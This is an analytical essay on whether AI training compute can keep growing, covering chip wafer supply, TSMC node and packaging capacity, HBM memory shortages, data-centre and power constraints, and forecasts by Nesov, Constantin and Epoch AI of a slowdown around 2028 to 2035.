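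If a new node no longer puts more transistors on each wafer, chipmakers can still increase AI compute by processing more wafers for AI chips. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI, although they used more than 90% of the HBM and advanced packaging. Most of the remaining logic went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so AI companies could get more by outbidding other buyers.

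That room is shrinking. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that TSMC's 3 nm factories have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company delayed maintenance. Customers have booked the 2 nm capacity through 2028. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that both nodes were still in short supply in the third quarter of 2026.

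TSMC's reported expansion plans imply that its combined 3 nm and 2 nm capacity would grow by roughly 40% a year. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that 3 nm capacity will rise from 180,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 210,000 in mid-2027, and 2 nm capacity from 90,000 to 110,000, a total increase of 19% in half a year. Another report put 2 nm capacity at 120,000 by the end of 2026, so the growth rate is uncertain.

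Wafer supply grows 40% a year, much more slowly than the computing power of the AI chips sold, which grows 2.5-fold a year. The rest of the growth has to come from better chips and a larger share of wafers for AI. If AI's share could rise from 12% in 2025 to 60% before other industries stopped giving up wafers, and performance per wafer improved as fast as performance per dollar, the 2.5-fold growth could continue until about 2032. AI would reach the 60% limit in about 2030 with no density gains, and in 2028 with no gains in performance per wafer at all.

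### Building times for factories, packaging and data centres

| Addition | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Packaging equipment | at least 7 to 9 months for delivery |
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | 2 years |
| Large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Major upgrade of an existing chip factory | 2 years |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years, including planning and permits |

The times for power plants and chip factories come from an essay by Epoch AI. ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver a lithography machine, and the factory then has to install it and raise the yield.

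TSMC's construction should ease the shortage late in the decade. The company has nearly 25 projects under way, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), and plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. Goldman Sachs expects it to invest $85 billion in 2027 and UBS expects $90 billion, compared with $60–64 billion in 2026. Both forecasts imply growth of roughly 40%, about the same as the planned growth in wafers.

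#### Packaging

TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, CoWoS, places logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Its capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, growing about 2.2-fold a year. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, a July 2026 article by Monica Chen, gives the next reported target, and 정's article mentions 260,000 by the end of 2028. If TSMC reaches 200,000 only at the end of 2027, growth will slow to about 1.7-fold a year through 2027 and 1.3-fold in 2028.

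Packaging is easier to expand than chipmaking because its equipment arrives sooner, but larger packages use up some of the new capacity. TSMC already makes packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing versions nine and 14 times that area.

#### Memory

HBM made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, compared with 15% for packaging and 13% for logic dies. Even if a new node halved the cost of logic dies, total component costs would fall by only 6% to 7%.

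A plateau in DRAM could therefore do more harm than one in logic. AI chips need more memory with each generation. Nvidia's H200 had 141 gigabytes, and the later B300 has 288. If DRAM cells shrink slowly, most of that increase has to come from additional wafers.

The main shortage moved from packaging to HBM during 2025, and advanced logic is likely to be next, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, while the chief executive of SK hynix has said it could last until 2030. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and lithography machines.

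Memory makers have good reason to want customers to share the risk of building a factory, because construction takes years and demand may have fallen by the time it opens. CNAS counts more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s and three today. TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the boom that followed ChatGPT, and the lower investment helped cause the 2026 shortage.

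#### Data centres

Data centres limit how many chips can work together. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That increase is close to the long-run trend. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019.

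For training compute to grow 5-fold a year, companies have to train models for longer or spread the training across more than one data centre, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. There is a limit to how long runs can get, because a run that takes too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and algorithms.

### Power without better efficiency

Electricity imposes a separate limit. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, expresses it as:

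Power × time = compute ÷ efficiency

Efficiency here means operations per joule. If power and efficiency both stay fixed, a company adds the same amount of compute every year, so its cumulative total grows in a straight line. With efficiency doubling β times a year, Lu's formula for the cumulative total after t years, in units of the first year's starting rate and counting one unit already done, is:

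1 + (2^(βt) − 1) ÷ (β × ln 2)

If efficiency doubles every two years (β = 0.5), the total after nine years is 63. If efficiency stays constant, the total is 10.

*AI in 2030* estimates that the power used by the largest training runs grows 2.1-fold a year, and that the energy they use grows about 3-fold because runs are also getting longer. Leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year, so training compute should grow about 4.2-fold a year (3 × 1.4), which is within the study's range of 4- to 5-fold. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow 2.9-fold a year. If chips also stopped getting more efficient, it would grow 2.1-fold, the same as power.

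On current trends, Epoch AI expects the largest training run in 2030 to need about 10 GW. If efficiency stopped improving at the end of 2026, the same run would need 38 GW. The world's AI data centres had a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Solar panels with batteries and gas generators that bypass the grid can add power quickly, but supplying 38 GW for one run by 2030 looks infeasible.

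A plateau in energy efficiency would also make the cost problem worse. Computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so the power needed per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. If neither improves, each increase in compute requires a proportional increase in both spending and power. Chips were a tighter limit than power in 2026, but power could become the tighter limit again if efficiency stalls while chip factories catch up.

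### The transistor cliff

Constantin argues most directly that AI scaling would stop if transistors stopped shrinking. Training compute is the product of training time, the number of processors, their peak speed and the share of that speed a program uses. Training runs already take months, and the share in use falls as companies connect more processors. If peak speed also stops rising, companies can increase compute only by buying more processors, which becomes extremely expensive.

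Constantin expected two physical limits by about 2030. Heat would make transistors switch at random once gates shrank to 4 to 5 nm long, and lithography would reach its finest useful resolution around 2029. In the pessimistic scenario, peak speed rises 100-fold by 2030 and then stays flat through the 2030s.

The essay also describes a "memory wall". Over 20 years, processor speed rose 90,000-fold, but the rate at which DRAM delivered data rose only 30-fold. A six-month run that uses 60% of its processors' speed spends about two and a half months moving data. Constantin calculated that if companies did not let that time more than double, training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040.

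The memory forecast soon proved wrong. Training compute grew 5-fold a year, or about 125-fold between 2023 and 2026. Every added processor comes with its own memory, but the calculation treated memory speed as a limit on the whole run. CNAS reports that the total data rate of AI companies' HBM has grown more than 4-fold a year. Programmers also found ways to move less data, as Constantin had said they might.

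The size limits are more distant than Constantin's essay suggests, because gates are much longer than node names imply. The IRDS roadmap puts the shortest practical gate at about 12 nm. But Constantin was too optimistic in expecting stacked designs to raise transistor density at least 10-fold by 2030. TSMC's densest logic cells will become less than 50% denser between N3E in 2023 and A14 in 2028.

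The economic part of the argument is stronger. Progress has continued mainly because companies were willing to spend far more on each training run, and their budgets are limited even if transistors do not stop shrinking soon.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates when that limit will arrive. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100s, with a combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Nesov expected a site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026 with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. That is about a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

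The cost of such systems rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably can't happen unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. When spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

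Nesov assumes that price-performance keeps improving, so a plateau would make the slowdown much worse. If price-performance improved 1.3-fold a year, the second 2,000-fold increase in training compute would take 29 years instead of 22. At 1.2-fold a year, it would take 42 years. If price-performance stopped improving, the increase would require more spending.

One reader of the essay objected with a supply-side estimate in which, after the slowdown, chip production rises 1.3-fold a year and hardware improves 1.2-fold a year. Combined growth would be 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. Another reader argued that competition would shrink Nvidia's profit margins and cut the cost of data centres by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut would save less than three years, because the same margin can be cut only once.

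The same reader expected chip factories to become a limit around 2028 even if investment continued. The effect on AI models would come later, since companies need time to make good use of the computers they already have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

So far, growth has slightly exceeded Nesov's projections. Colossus 2 has a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, more than Nesov projected for 2026. CNAS reports that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes Claude, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. Five large technology companies plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI, so a $140 billion system in 2028 no longer looks extreme.

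The same trends still make a slowdown in compute spending growth between 2028 and 2030 more likely than not. Anthropic's spending on compute grows 4-fold a year and had reached nearly $40 billion annualised by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $640 billion, nearly as much as those five companies together plan to invest in 2026.

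### Longer waits for larger clusters

Epoch AI has also argued that growth will slow because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A $10 billion cluster may need its own data centre and power plant, and a $300 billion one would need new chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it.

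The delay matters because investors do not want to risk hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They prefer to fund one step, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. When projects take longer, investors must wait longer before each decision. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's computing stock reaches a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but accounting for the longer waits moves that date to about 2035.

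This argument applies to a company's whole stock of chips. The largest training runs can keep growing 5-fold a year for another year or two if the company gives them a bigger share of the chips.

Construction can also go faster than the estimate allows. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and investors may learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished product. Epoch AI's later data put the building time for gigawatt-scale data centres at 2.1 years, at the low end of the two to three years Epoch had allowed for very large sites.

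The evidence so far is mixed. The estimate assumed OpenAI's computing stock would grow 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's spending on compute has grown 3-fold and Anthropic's 4-fold. Growth in the total computing power of chips sold has slowed from 6-fold a year to 2.5-fold. This could mean that long building times already limit the industry as a whole while the leading companies take a larger share of supply.

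### The case that money and design outweigh the node

The opposite view is that transistor improvements account for only a small part of current growth. Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, though both are made on the same family of nodes. Newer systems also have faster memory and connections between chips, so the amount of work AI agents can do on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

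Lu's paper supports this view by splitting efficiency into four factors: the silicon, the number format, the structure of the model, and the software that coordinates the chips. A plateau in transistors would stop only part of the progress in the first. Improvements elsewhere can be fast. The compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years. These gains let a company get a better model from the same amount of training compute, but they do not increase that amount.

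*AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that AI hardware could still improve at least 50-fold. At 40% a year, that improvement would take more than a decade.

This case is convincing for the next few years but weakens with time. The node matters little to compute in 2028 but will matter considerably more by 2035. Spending cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for another decade. Number formats have little room left to shrink, as Epoch AI also notes. Designers may not find the improvements within the 50-fold theoretical margin on schedule, and some of those improvements may require better transistors.

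### AI revenue and chip research

In the three cases, spending and price-performance are independent, but AI revenue pays for much of the research that improves chips. High-performance computing brings in two-thirds of TSMC's revenue. When AI companies buy more chips, TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers can afford more engineers and more experimental production. If AI spending levels off, their research budgets probably will too, while each new node costs more to develop than the last.

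Slow spending is therefore likely to come with slow improvement in price-performance. The most optimistic row of the slow-spending table gives 1,090 times as much training compute by 2035, but if research also suffers, the range of 44 to 500 times in the other two rows is more realistic.

The effect would take years to appear, because TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a process, build the capacity and increase production. Research funded by the 2026 boom will therefore reach factories between 2031 and 2033. A fall in AI spending in 2029 would mainly affect nodes of the mid-2030s, though TSMC could also postpone factories for earlier ones. One of Nesov's readers expected unusually large gains in performance per dollar before 2030, as the recent increase in research spending begins to produce results.

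Phone and PC sales would still fund some research after an AI downturn, as they did before the boom, but phones now bring in a much smaller share of TSMC's revenue than high-performance computing does. TSMC would probably respond by leaving more time between nodes. If a new node arrived every four years instead of every 2.8, with the same 20% density gain per node, density would grow 4.7% a year instead of 6.7%.
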